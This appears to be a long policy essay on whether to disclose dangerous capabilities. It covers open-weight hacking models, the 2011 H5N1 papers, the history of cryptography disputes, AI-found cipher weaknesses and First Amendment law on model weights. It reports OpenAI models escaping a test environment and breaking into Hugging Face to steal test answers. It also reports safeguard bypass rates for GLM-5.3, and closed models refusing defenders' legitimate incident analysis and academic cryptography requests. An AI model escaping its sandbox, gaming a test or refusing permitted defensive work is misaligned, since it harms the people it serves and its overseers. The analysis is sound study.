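Z.ai also kept a public ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, as Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The ledger helps defenders, but maintainers have to fix an average of nine flaws per project. A maintainer who received a report at the start of the two weeks before the weights came out, and took the customary 90 days to fix the flaw, would have finished about 11 weeks after the release.

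GLM-5.3 built 50 complete, working attacks in 410 attempts, close to Mythos Preview's 56, according to Blanco (2026) in *GLM-5.3*. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious users could do, although it could also help defenders.

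Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it had an interest in this comparison. But CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, which independently supports the finding about ability. The safeguard figures matter less than they seem to, because anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away.

Baptista and Chen report that GLM-5.3 found flaws about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 but was weaker at turning them into attacks. This difference may favour defenders, because a maintainer mainly needs to know where the flaw is, while a criminal needs a working attack. The advantage is limited, since defenders also use working attacks to prove that a flaw is real and to decide which flaws to fix first.

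Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who wrote on 6 October that no serious attack had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The absence of such reports does count against the most alarming short-term forecasts, but victims may take more than a month to notice an intrusion, and they often cannot tell which model an attacker ran on private machines.

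### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, faced that difficulty in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into part of its internal systems over a weekend. The company noticed the intrusion partly because it was using language models to sort its security alerts. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the intruder had done, which passwords and keys it had reached, and which actions were decoys. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

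Hugging Face's staff had first tried commercial closed models. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the services' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. According to Fortune (2026), the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and they "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and ran it on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to another company.

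Hugging Face did not know what had attacked it, and suggested it was either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the attack had come from its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse in order to measure their hacking skills. They escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers.

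We can therefore learn nothing from the attack about criminals who use open weights. But one of the intruders was a model that OpenAI never intended to release, so withholding a model from the public does not prevent all the harm it can do.

The incident suggests that open weights help defenders, but only up to a point. CAISI had rated GLM-5.2's hacking skills as similar to those of Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. Hugging Face could manage with a model five months behind because it needed one that would do the analysis, and the best models refused. A rule that blocked only open models more capable than GLM-5.2 would still have allowed this defence. However, CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards also allowed it to help people develop attacks.

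Developers of closed models can instead relax their filters for defenders they have vetted. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme only after the break-in, and a company under attack at a weekend cannot wait for approval. SANS, which trains security staff, considered the refusals a more important lesson than the break-in. Hugging Face advises defenders to check a capable model and have it ready on their own machines before an incident, but adds that this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. An AI company can follow this advice more easily than a small hospital, which may have neither the hardware nor the staff to run a model.

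### The dispute over the influenza papers

Biologists have been arguing about similar questions for longer, with less hope of a quick fix. In 2011 two teams found that H5N1 bird flu could gain the ability to spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a rough stand-in for people. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted one to *Nature*.

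The US government, which had funded the work, consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts whose advice did not bind the journals. In December 2011 the government announced that the board had unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government would try to arrange access to those details for people with a legitimate need. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the board wanted to warn of the danger without giving the method to people who could apply it but not discover it.

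In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in research that might make H5N1 more transmissible. The following month, the World Health Organization convened 22 people in Geneva, many of them influenza specialists. They agreed it would be better to delay the papers and then publish them in full. Laboratories that monitor bird flu might need the details, and nobody had a practical system for deciding who should receive them or for stopping recipients from passing them on.

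The advisory board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to do the same with Fouchier's. The majority no longer thought the papers would immediately enable misuse, and had heard new evidence that the details could improve surveillance. Fouchier's revision also explained more clearly that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. Michael Osterholm, who voted against, complained afterwards that the choice of speakers and the agenda had favoured publication.

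*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government granted an export licence. The research pause, planned for 60 days, lasted until January 2013.

Few attackers could have made these discoveries independently, and few could have used them without a specialised laboratory. Publication therefore helped only a small group, but that group might have included a state weapons programme. Shevlane and Dafoe note that decisions about disclosure, right or wrong, matter more when the potential harm is larger. Even a few capable readers were a serious concern because the possible result was a pandemic.

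The benefit to defenders depended mainly on surveillance. If a laboratory knows which changes in a virus are worrying, it can look for them in samples from birds and patients, and governments can respond early. Critics such as the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch replied that this would not help much because surveillance was too patchy and predictions from a virus's genes were too unreliable. Knowing the changes could still help scientists choose which strains to study or prepare vaccines against, even if it could not provide a dependable warning of a pandemic.

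Vaccines also take much longer to distribute than software patches. In his July reply for Anthropic, Amodei based his estimate of several years on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines. That estimate is a little too pessimistic about developing a vaccine, since the first people received an authorised one within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome. Making and distributing enough doses for everyone took much longer, and many people refused them.

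The board's task was awkward partly because it was consulted so late. Both teams had finished their experiments, and Fouchier had already described the results at a conference in September 2011. In March 2012 the US government adopted a policy requiring its agencies to review certain dangerous biological research while they were funding it, so that they would consider the risks before a manuscript reached a journal.

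### Vetted access and missing data

A Microsoft study later used the kind of access system that the board had lacked in 2012. Companies that sell custom DNA use software to check orders for known dangerous sequences. In 2023 a team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz began testing whether AI protein-design tools could get around these checks. Working only on computers, the team generated more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern and ran them through four screening programs, which missed many of them.

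The researchers treated this like a software flaw. They privately told the programs' makers and government officials about it, and helped develop patches before publishing the study in *Science* in October 2025. The patched programs caught an average of 97% of the versions most likely to keep their harmful function. This is also a computer estimate, because the researchers did not make the proteins.

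*Science* published the main findings but not the sensitive data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit in Geneva, holds this material and decides who can access it, with stricter conditions for the more dangerous parts. Microsoft gave the organisation money to run the system so that it can still review requests years from now.

Most of the measured benefit came from the patches. A few screening programs serve many DNA companies, so a patch could spread almost as it does in software, but it has no effect at a company that doesn't screen its orders. The effect of the access rules is harder to measure. They may stop someone who needs ready-made data, but they are a weaker obstacle to a skilled team, which could use the same openly available design tools the researchers used.

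Some developers withhold data from the model instead. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its genome model Evo 2 on DNA from across the tree of life but left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. It kept viruses that infect bacteria. Doctors hope to use these viruses against antibiotic-resistant infections. The published model performed poorly on the excluded viruses, as the institute had intended.

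A team led by James Black then retrained Evo 2 on some of the missing material and recovered part of the lost ability. In one prediction task involving a virus it had not seen, the retrained model scored about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Maiwald and colleagues restored much more of the lost ability in their protein models. The exclusion is therefore a modest barrier whose strength varies with the model and the task.

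Vetted access to viral genomes is easy to get around because public databases already contain so many of them. It would be more useful for new experimental results, which an attacker cannot download elsewhere. But the rules would have to admit laboratories in the countries where outbreaks begin, because they often supply the samples and are the first that need to recognise a dangerous strain.

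## Fifty years of dispute over open cryptography research

Cryptographers design ciphers and publish ways to break them. The US government has tried several times since 1976 to limit what they publish. Most of those attempts ended long enough ago to compare the warnings about publication with what followed. The dispute resumed in 2026, when AI companies found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.

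### Why cryptographers attack one another's ciphers

A cipher scrambles a message using a secret number, called a key, so that only someone with the right key can read it. For almost every cipher in everyday use, nobody can prove that there is no shortcut to finding the key. The main evidence that a cipher is strong is that many capable people have tried to break it and failed. The designer's failure to break it adds little evidence, because someone who missed a weakness while designing a cipher will probably miss it again while testing it.

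A cipher can keep messages secret even when its design is public. The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a good system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) relied on this principle when it chose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It invited anyone to submit designs in 1997, let rival teams attack them in public, and picked a Belgian entry in 2000. AES now protects much of the world's stored data and web traffic.

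Public attacks can also remove a bad design before people depend on it. SIKE, a scheme meant to resist future quantum computers, had reached the fourth round of another NIST contest when two researchers in Belgium broke it in 2022 with a program that took about an hour on a single processor core. Cryptographers had been studying the idea behind SIKE for over ten years, so long scrutiny doesn't guarantee that flaws will be found, and the number and skill of the people looking also matter.

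### The first round, 1976 to 1981

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to write to each other secretly had to share a key in advance, for example by courier. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way to agree on a key over a line that anyone could tap.

Suppose Alice and Bob publicly agree on the numbers 23 and 5. Alice secretly picks 3, raises 5 to the third power, divides by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 10. Bob secretly picks 7 and by the same method sends Alice 17. Alice then raises 17 to the third power, Bob raises 10 to the seventh, and after dividing by 23 both have a remainder of 14, which is their key. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 10 and 17 but would have to work out one of the secret powers to find the key. That is easy with numbers this small but, as far as anyone had published, hopeless with numbers hundreds of digits long. Elliptic-curve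 cryptography, which later became standard on websites and phones, does something similar with points on a curve and needs much shorter keys.

This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own. In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer, writing as a private citizen, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that its cryptography publications and conferences might break export law, which classed technical information about ciphers as munitions. At a conference that October, Hellman presented two students' work himself because Stanford's lawyers worried about the students' legal position. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had promised to post a paper on their new RSA cipher to anyone who sent a stamped envelope. They held back the copies for months while lawyers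 studied the question, but the government prosecuted nobody.

The next attempt had legal force because it relied on a 1951 law that lets the government forbid an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application. In April 1978 the government issued secrecy orders to George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who had designed a cipher device, and to Carl Nicolai, whose group in Seattle had invented a cheap voice scrambler. Each faced up to two years in prison for talking about his own work. Both men went to the press, and the government withdrew the orders within the year.

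Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then tried persuasion. Beginning in late 1978, he publicly warned that open publication could help foreign governments protect their messages and attack American ones, and he raised the possibility of a law to control it. At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education set up a study group, which in 1981 recommended a voluntary system. Authors could send the agency a manuscript before publication, the agency could ask for changes, and the authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

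Some researchers sent in papers, and the agency seldom objected. The system faded as the field grew, particularly abroad, where authors had no reason to take part. It also could not stop a determined leaker. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students. A reviewer passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online and faced no consequences.

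### The second round, 1991 to 2000

By the 1990s the dispute covered products as well as papers. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. It soon spread abroad, and federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years over a possible export violation before dropping the case. His supporters printed the source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover books, and volunteers overseas scanned it back into a computer.

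In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while government agencies kept copies of the keys. The following year Matt Blaze, who later published the attack on master-key locks, found a flaw. Each call carried a block of data that let officials identify the key, but the chip checked that block with a number only 16 bits long. A caller could try up to 65,536 fake blocks until the chip accepted one, and then talk without leaving officials a usable key. Finding a block that worked took about 42 minutes on average. The administration eventually dropped the plan.

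Meanwhile, export rules forced American companies to weaken the encryption in products they sold abroad. Foreign competitors did not face this restriction. In 1998, a civil liberties group built a machine for under $250,000 that found a key for the government's older encryption standard in 56 hours. In January 2000, while lawsuits by the academics Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger were still in court, the government let companies sell strong encryption to most foreign customers after a technical review.

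The weak keys did harm long after the rule ended. In 2015 researchers found that about a third of secure websites still accepted export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them. This endangered Americans as well as the foreigners the restriction was meant for.

### What the outcomes can and cannot settle

These episodes are good evidence that the US government could not stop strong ciphers from spreading. Mathematicians at the British agency GCHQ had worked out public-key cryptography by the mid-1970s and kept it secret until 1997, but Diffie and Hellman found the central idea independently. Publication also benefited the public, since online shopping and banking depend on these ciphers. It is harder to judge how much publication hurt the NSA's ability to read messages, because the agency does not disclose which ones it failed to read.

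One case supports the argument for secrecy. In 1974 IBM's designers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers by comparing how small changes in a message alter the scrambled result. They designed the government's standard cipher to withstand it and, at the NSA's request, told nobody how. The attack stayed secret for about 16 years, until two Israeli researchers rediscovered it and published it in 1990. Few people outside government knew how to look for such attacks during that period.

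The earlier disputes are an imperfect guide to AI for another reason. Diffie, Hellman and Zimmermann were mostly publishing defences, and the government objected because the defences worked. Publishing an attack on a cipher in use weakens security until people replace the cipher, but cryptographers usually have a replacement. Their record offers little guidance on knowledge for which no defence exists, such as how to make a virus that no vaccine stops.

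Replacing a cipher is also incomplete protection, because a spy agency can record messages encrypted with the old cipher and read them once it learns how to break it.

### The AI findings of 2026

The first results, in July 2026, put nobody's data at risk. Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in two ciphers, according to CyberScoop's *Here’s what Anthropic found when it turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms*. One was HAWK, a proposed post-quantum scheme for digital signatures, meaning it was designed to withstand quantum computers. Digital signatures let a recipient check who sent a message and that nobody altered it.

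Working with a human researcher, the model found a hidden symmetry in the structure behind HAWK that halved its effective key strength. An attack meant to take about 2^128 steps would instead take about 2^64, which is billions of billions of times fewer. Doubling the key size would compensate, but HAWK would lose most of the efficiency that made it attractive.

The second target was a version of AES with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the ten or more in the full cipher. The model, working largely on its own, made the best known attack 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still needs far more data than anyone could collect and does not work on full AES.

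Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, before publishing. CyberScoop reports that the company also raised, but had not resolved, the question of how researchers should respond if a model found a flaw in encryption that people already rely on.

On 30 November Anthropic published further results on lattices, the grid-like mathematical structures behind several post-quantum standards. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the company showed the results to outside cryptographers and the government before publishing them. The attack they describe needs a quantum computer far more powerful than any that exists. Two days later the government announced something more serious, and many people confused the two announcements.

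### What officials and companies have confirmed

On 2 December the NSA, the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. The NSA separately told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists eight companies that supported a faster move, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. According to reporting collected in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), British officials confirmed that an undisclosed finding exists.

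Three days later, Anthropic (2026) explained in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, have always been there, and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They promised safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, but did not announce a pause.

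Three days later, Anthropic changed its rules for customers. The new policy, quoted in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, an essay by the University of Michigan cryptographer Paul Grubbs (2026), forbids using Claude to find new ways of breaking widely used cryptography or "to solve the mathematical problems its security relies on." Customers can still add encryption to an app or look for bugs in cryptographic code. *Anthropic bans Claude from breaking encryption* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the filters cover Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

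Anthropic expects the filters to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on Opus, about one in 17,000. Cryptographers are a tiny share of its customers but could account for many of the blocked sessions, so this figure doesn't show how the filters affect them. Anthropic concedes that the filters may block the design of new ciphers and some work in number theory. The filters also apply to security professionals the company has already vetted, so it isn't offering the usual remedy of wider access for trusted defenders.

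### What remains reported, inferred or denied

Neither the government nor the companies have named the affected ciphers. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the available clues. The head of Cloudflare, an internet company that officials had briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the algorithms the NSA wanted removed that there was an attack on common elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that one widely used curve was "broken". Cryptographers call a cipher broken if any attack on it is faster than its designers intended, even one too slow to carry out.

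Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all stopped AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One dated Anthropic's pause to October, and both dated Google's to November. VandeHei (2026) also reports the request in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, but says it is unclear whether every company complied. He writes that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

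The same two sources told Reuters that the NSA was considering further rules under which researchers doing sensitive work at AI companies might need security clearances and the agency might get the first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be legal requirements or who would enforce them.

*NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that on 8 December the NSA disputed accounts of a requested pause. According to Grubbs, the agency said it works with AI companies to protect their research from foreign spies and denied trying to slow technological progress. This denial does not rule out a narrower request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said publicly that the government was right to decide how such work is done and who sees the results.

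### The case against restriction

Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, distinguishes caution in disclosing a discovery from slowing discovery itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She supports giving officials and engineers time to respond before details are released. But she thinks people should trust a cipher because it has survived serious attack, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but cryptographers have made the same argument for decades.

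AI arguably makes the argument stronger. People trust existing ciphers because they have withstood human attackers, but AI models have now found weaknesses that those attackers missed. Nobody knows how far to trust the post-quantum standards that will replace these ciphers until AI has attacked them just as hard. Under a ban on such attacks, people would move the world's data to ciphers that had not been fully tested with the best available tools.

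Grubbs worries most about who would lose access to capable models. Engineers need these models to work out which systems a new attack endangers and to design replacements, so badly made filters could delay repairs. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions while startups and independent researchers go without. He also predicts that some cryptographers will leave the United States, or join AI companies and do research that is effectively secret. In the long run, he fears, the NSA could "win the next Crypto War without firing a shot".

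Some of this is already visible. Colleagues have told Grubbs that the models now refuse their ordinary academic requests, and Anthropic admits the risk in its notice. Grubbs's prediction of an exodus is much more speculative, since the formal limits are only days old and researchers can still use pen, paper and other companies' models.

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues from the NSA's record in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (2026). He cites the Clipper chip as proof that government safeguards can create weaknesses, but the flaw Blaze found let callers escape surveillance without exposing them to eavesdroppers. His other example, a NIST standard for generating the random numbers that make keys, is stronger. The NSA influenced the standard, and whoever had chosen its constants could have predicted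 its output. NIST withdrew it after documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 deepened the suspicion.

Castro's history is a reason to distrust the NSA as sole gatekeeper. An agency that breaks foreign codes gains from knowing about a flaw before anyone repairs it, so a guaranteed first look could help it spy as well as defend. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew of these weaknesses, a question nobody outside it can answer. He adds that the government's procedure for deciding whether to reveal software flaws favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of ciphers. None of this shows that publishing a new attack immediately would be safe, and neither Castro nor Goldwasser proposes doing so.

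### The case for restriction

The most practical reason for restriction is that a weak cipher cannot be replaced quickly. Every website, phone, bank card and car that depends on it needs a different cipher, and some need new hardware. Post-quantum standards already exist, but deploying them takes longer than distributing a software patch. Matishak and Martin report that a June 2026 executive order gives federal agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, until 2031 for signatures, and until 2035 for everything else. The NSA suggests larger RSA keys as a stopgap for systems that cannot change yet.

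Soghoian fears that a rushed conversion with too little testing could take important systems offline. If keeping an attack secret for a year allows an orderly conversion, hospitals and banks benefit as well as spies.

Supporters of restriction also worry about theft. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to crack encryption, VandeHei reports. A finding that fits in a few pages is easier to steal than a model's weights, and no one can steal a discovery from a company that never made it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts this point in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (2026), but notes that the companies have put far more effort into the models than into the code-breaking. Someone who stole a model could use it to repeat the research.

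Filters on public models have a separate justification, which is that a pause inside three companies would achieve little if any customer could ask their models to do the work. But the filters face the same difficulty that flaw-finding posed. Altman, who supports government control, pointed out that people designing a new cipher also have to look for attacks on it, and that those attacks may work on older ciphers too.

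### Whether a pause at a few laboratories can hold

Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not, since "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Mowshowitz disagrees, and thinks governments can restrict this kind of mathematics quite well in practice. Differential cryptanalysis suggests he could be right where few people can do the work, but the number who can is now rising with each new model.

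One can roughly estimate how long a pause might last by assuming that the leading companies' models were good enough to find the weaknesses by October 2026, when Anthropic reportedly stopped, and that rivals remain a constant length of time behind.

| Estimated lag | Basis | When rivals could repeat the work |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Some estimates of China's lag, cited by a source in Geo News | January 2027 |
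| 4 to 7 months | The UK AI Security Institute's July measurement of open models' hacking skills | February to May 2027 |
| 6 to 9 months | The investor Nic Carter, quoted by Mowshowitz | April to July 2027 |
| 12 months | Mowshowitz's own guess | October 2027 |

Anthropic and OpenAI intend to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner. Under most of these estimates, a pause would last through much of that work. Even the longest estimated pause would end more than two years before the first federal deadline, although NIST has promised a faster timetable.

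The lag in code-breaking may differ from the lag in general ability. If cracking a cipher takes enormous computing power, as the companies seem to believe, rivals with fewer chips could need longer than the table suggests. But foreign governments employ mathematicians too, and those governments learned from the December warnings that there was something to find. Valsorda narrowed down the likely target from the NSA's advice alone. Competitors had received the same kind of hint from OpenAI's release of o1.

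Stopping the search also has different effects from hiding its results. Suppose today's ciphers have two serious flaws, and the companies have found only one. If they keep it secret while a small, well-guarded team goes on looking, defenders can prepare for both flaws, though a spy could steal both findings. If they stop looking, the second flaw stays unknown until a rival's model can find it, and the rival may not warn anyone. Mowshowitz adds that a long pause causes trouble later, because the models keep improving and would find many weaknesses quickly once work resumed.

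A total halt therefore makes sense only until the work is secured, and becomes harder to defend as rivals catch up. Grubbs recounts that the Financial Times described a request closer to the guarded team, in which the companies would confine further research to small groups cooperating with the NSA. This would keep the search going, but the public would depend on the agency to share what it learned in time for them to change their ciphers.

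## How law treats published research, code and model weights

American officials have few legal ways to stop people from publishing unclassified research, which helps explain why the NSA has so often relied on persuasion with cryptographers. Officials have much more power over technology that its owner keeps private. Model weights are hard to categorize because they work like a machine, but anyone who has them can post them online like a paper.

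### Cold War rules for university research

In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was gaining military know-how from open laboratories and conferences. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, asked a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to study the problem. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), is usually called the Corson report. The panel had to weigh the short-term risk that rivals would use American research against the long-term benefit of open science, which also improved American military technology.

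The panel found that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of technology, but far more through spying and ordinary purchases than through open university research. It recommended leaving most university research alone and classifying the small part that needed secrecy. For a narrow grey area it proposed lighter limits, such as having researchers send a manuscript to the funding agency at the same time as the journal. A field belonged there only if it was moving quickly from theory to application, had direct military uses and would soon help Soviet forces. The United States also had to be the only source of the knowledge, or share it only with countries that guarded it equally well. That last condition would keep much of today's AI research out of the grey area, because Chinese developers publish models that are only months behind American ones.

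Admiral Inman, who had warned cryptographers about open publication, spoke of how difficult it was to find a "workable and just balance" (quoted in Corson, 1983, *What price security?*). The Reagan administration settled on one in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985). The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The White House said the products of such research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security required control, the government would classify the work.

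Academics were relieved, but an early commentary, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, found a loophole that would let the administration reassert control. The directive permits restrictions on unclassified research if a statute provides for them, as export law does.

NSDD-189 has little to do with AI companies because it covers federally funded research and excludes proprietary work and industrial development, which include most frontier training runs. Officials also usually cannot classify a model that a company trains with its own money, because they can generally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls.

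### How publication ends export control

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover software and technical information as well as physical goods. Under section 734.7, they stop applying to most unclassified software and technology once it is available to the public without limits on sharing it. Placing it in a public library, presenting it at an open conference or posting it on a public website is enough.

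This makes sense for a paper, since a licence cannot keep a published formula from foreign readers. The result is stranger for a tool. If the government put a model's weights on its control list, a company would need a licence to send them to one laboratory in Beijing but, on the usual reading of the rules, would not need one to post them online for anyone to download.

The exclusion has exceptions. Since 2020 the Commerce Department has kept export controls on files that let a 3D printer or machine tool make a gun, even after somebody posts them online. People who publish source code for non-standard encryption must still notify the government. Officials could try to write a similar exception for model weights, though somebody would challenge it in court.

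In January 2025 President Joe Biden's administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The rule did not cover published weights because officials judged that their benefits still outweighed the risks. A developer could therefore have avoided the licence requirement by publishing a model's weights, even though this would have made them available to the governments the rule was meant to stop. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the withdrawal also removed the entry on the control list that would have covered weights.

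### Whether code and weights are speech

Any American rule against publishing weights would have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders or licence requirements that stop people from publishing rather than punishing them afterwards.

In March 1979, a federal judge in Wisconsin became one of the few to block the publication of technical information. The magazine *The Progressive* had planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts nuclear weapons data even when a private person works them out. The judge reasoned that a mistaken ban would restrict press freedom, while a mistaken publication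 might contribute to nuclear war. In September, a Madison newspaper printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November.

The order is a weak precedent because no appeals court ever ruled on it. It also depended on the Atomic Energy Act, which the National Academies panel called a "unique statutory basis" for controlling information about nuclear weapons. Congress has passed nothing like it for AI. But the judge reasoned, much as people who favor withholding weights do now, that an irreversible mistake is worse than a delay. The case ended when somebody else published, and a restriction on one AI developer might end the same way.

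Software raised a new difficulty because a program both explains a method and carries it out. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, describes how this arose in the encryption lawsuits of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, needed the State Department's permission to publish a cipher called Snuffle and a paper about it, and officials refused. In 1999 a majority of a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the West Coast, ruled for Bernstein. They held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. They expressly limited the ruling to source code and did not decide whether object code, the form a computer runs, has the same protection. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could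 rehear the case, but the dispute ended before that panel ruled. The opinion therefore has no legal force, although other courts often cite it.

In 2000 Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won a ruling that still stands, in which the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code as a means of exchanging ideas about programming. The court left the export rules in place and sent the case back to a lower court, adding that judges should consider what a program can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it. "Code is speech", the slogan that many programmers took from Bernstein's case, is therefore true of some code, but the law can still regulate that code.

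Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that weights don't get even this much protection. People write source code partly for other people to read, while weights are unreadable and serve mainly to make a computer produce answers. He also argues that weights don't become speech just because someone could learn from them how the model works. The legal scholar Orin Kerr pointed out that the best way to explain a padlock is to hand one over, and nobody thinks this makes padlocks speech. Rozenshtein allows for exceptions, such as a law that kept people from using a model at all, which might violate their rights, or weights published mainly as a protest against regulation.

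Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, takes the opposite view, arguing that a language model's weights are data representing a huge collection of speech and that its developers make editorial choices about what to include. For example, a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that compiling other people's speech can itself be expressive, even when algorithms do much of the compiling. Paradis doesn't think it matters that weights are unreadable, since a digital photograph is also a list of numbers until software decodes it.

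The comparison with a photograph is imperfect because decoding a photograph recovers a picture that somebody took, while running a model produces text that nobody wrote. Paradis accepts that models abstract their data much further than photographs do but sees nothing in existing doctrine that makes this important. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* disagrees, at least about model outputs. It argues that if ChatGPT outputs a preference for Paul over the other Beatles, that is not a message from anyone at OpenAI. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, replies that Americans have a right to receive information regardless of its source. The sources also disagree about which parts of an AI system deserve protection. Paradis would protect weights more strongly than algorithms because algorithms are instructions, while Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*,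 think the First Amendment probably covers algorithms but not weights.

If a court sided with Paradis, it would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing a pandemic would surely count as compelling, so the dispute would be over the tailoring. A rule that covered only models shown to be capable of helping someone make a virus would probably do better than one based on model size, and much better than one based on the political views in a model's output.

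Lawmakers may not need to know whether model weights are speech before they design a licensing system. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers this unclear but argues that any such system should include First Amendment protections anyway. The Supreme Court described such protections in a 1965 case about film censorship. The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to uphold a ban, and prove that the film was not protected speech. The deadline would be the hardest requirement to apply to AI, because evaluators may need weeks to find out what a model can do and cannot undo a release that they approve too soon.

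### The June 2026 order against Fable and Mythos

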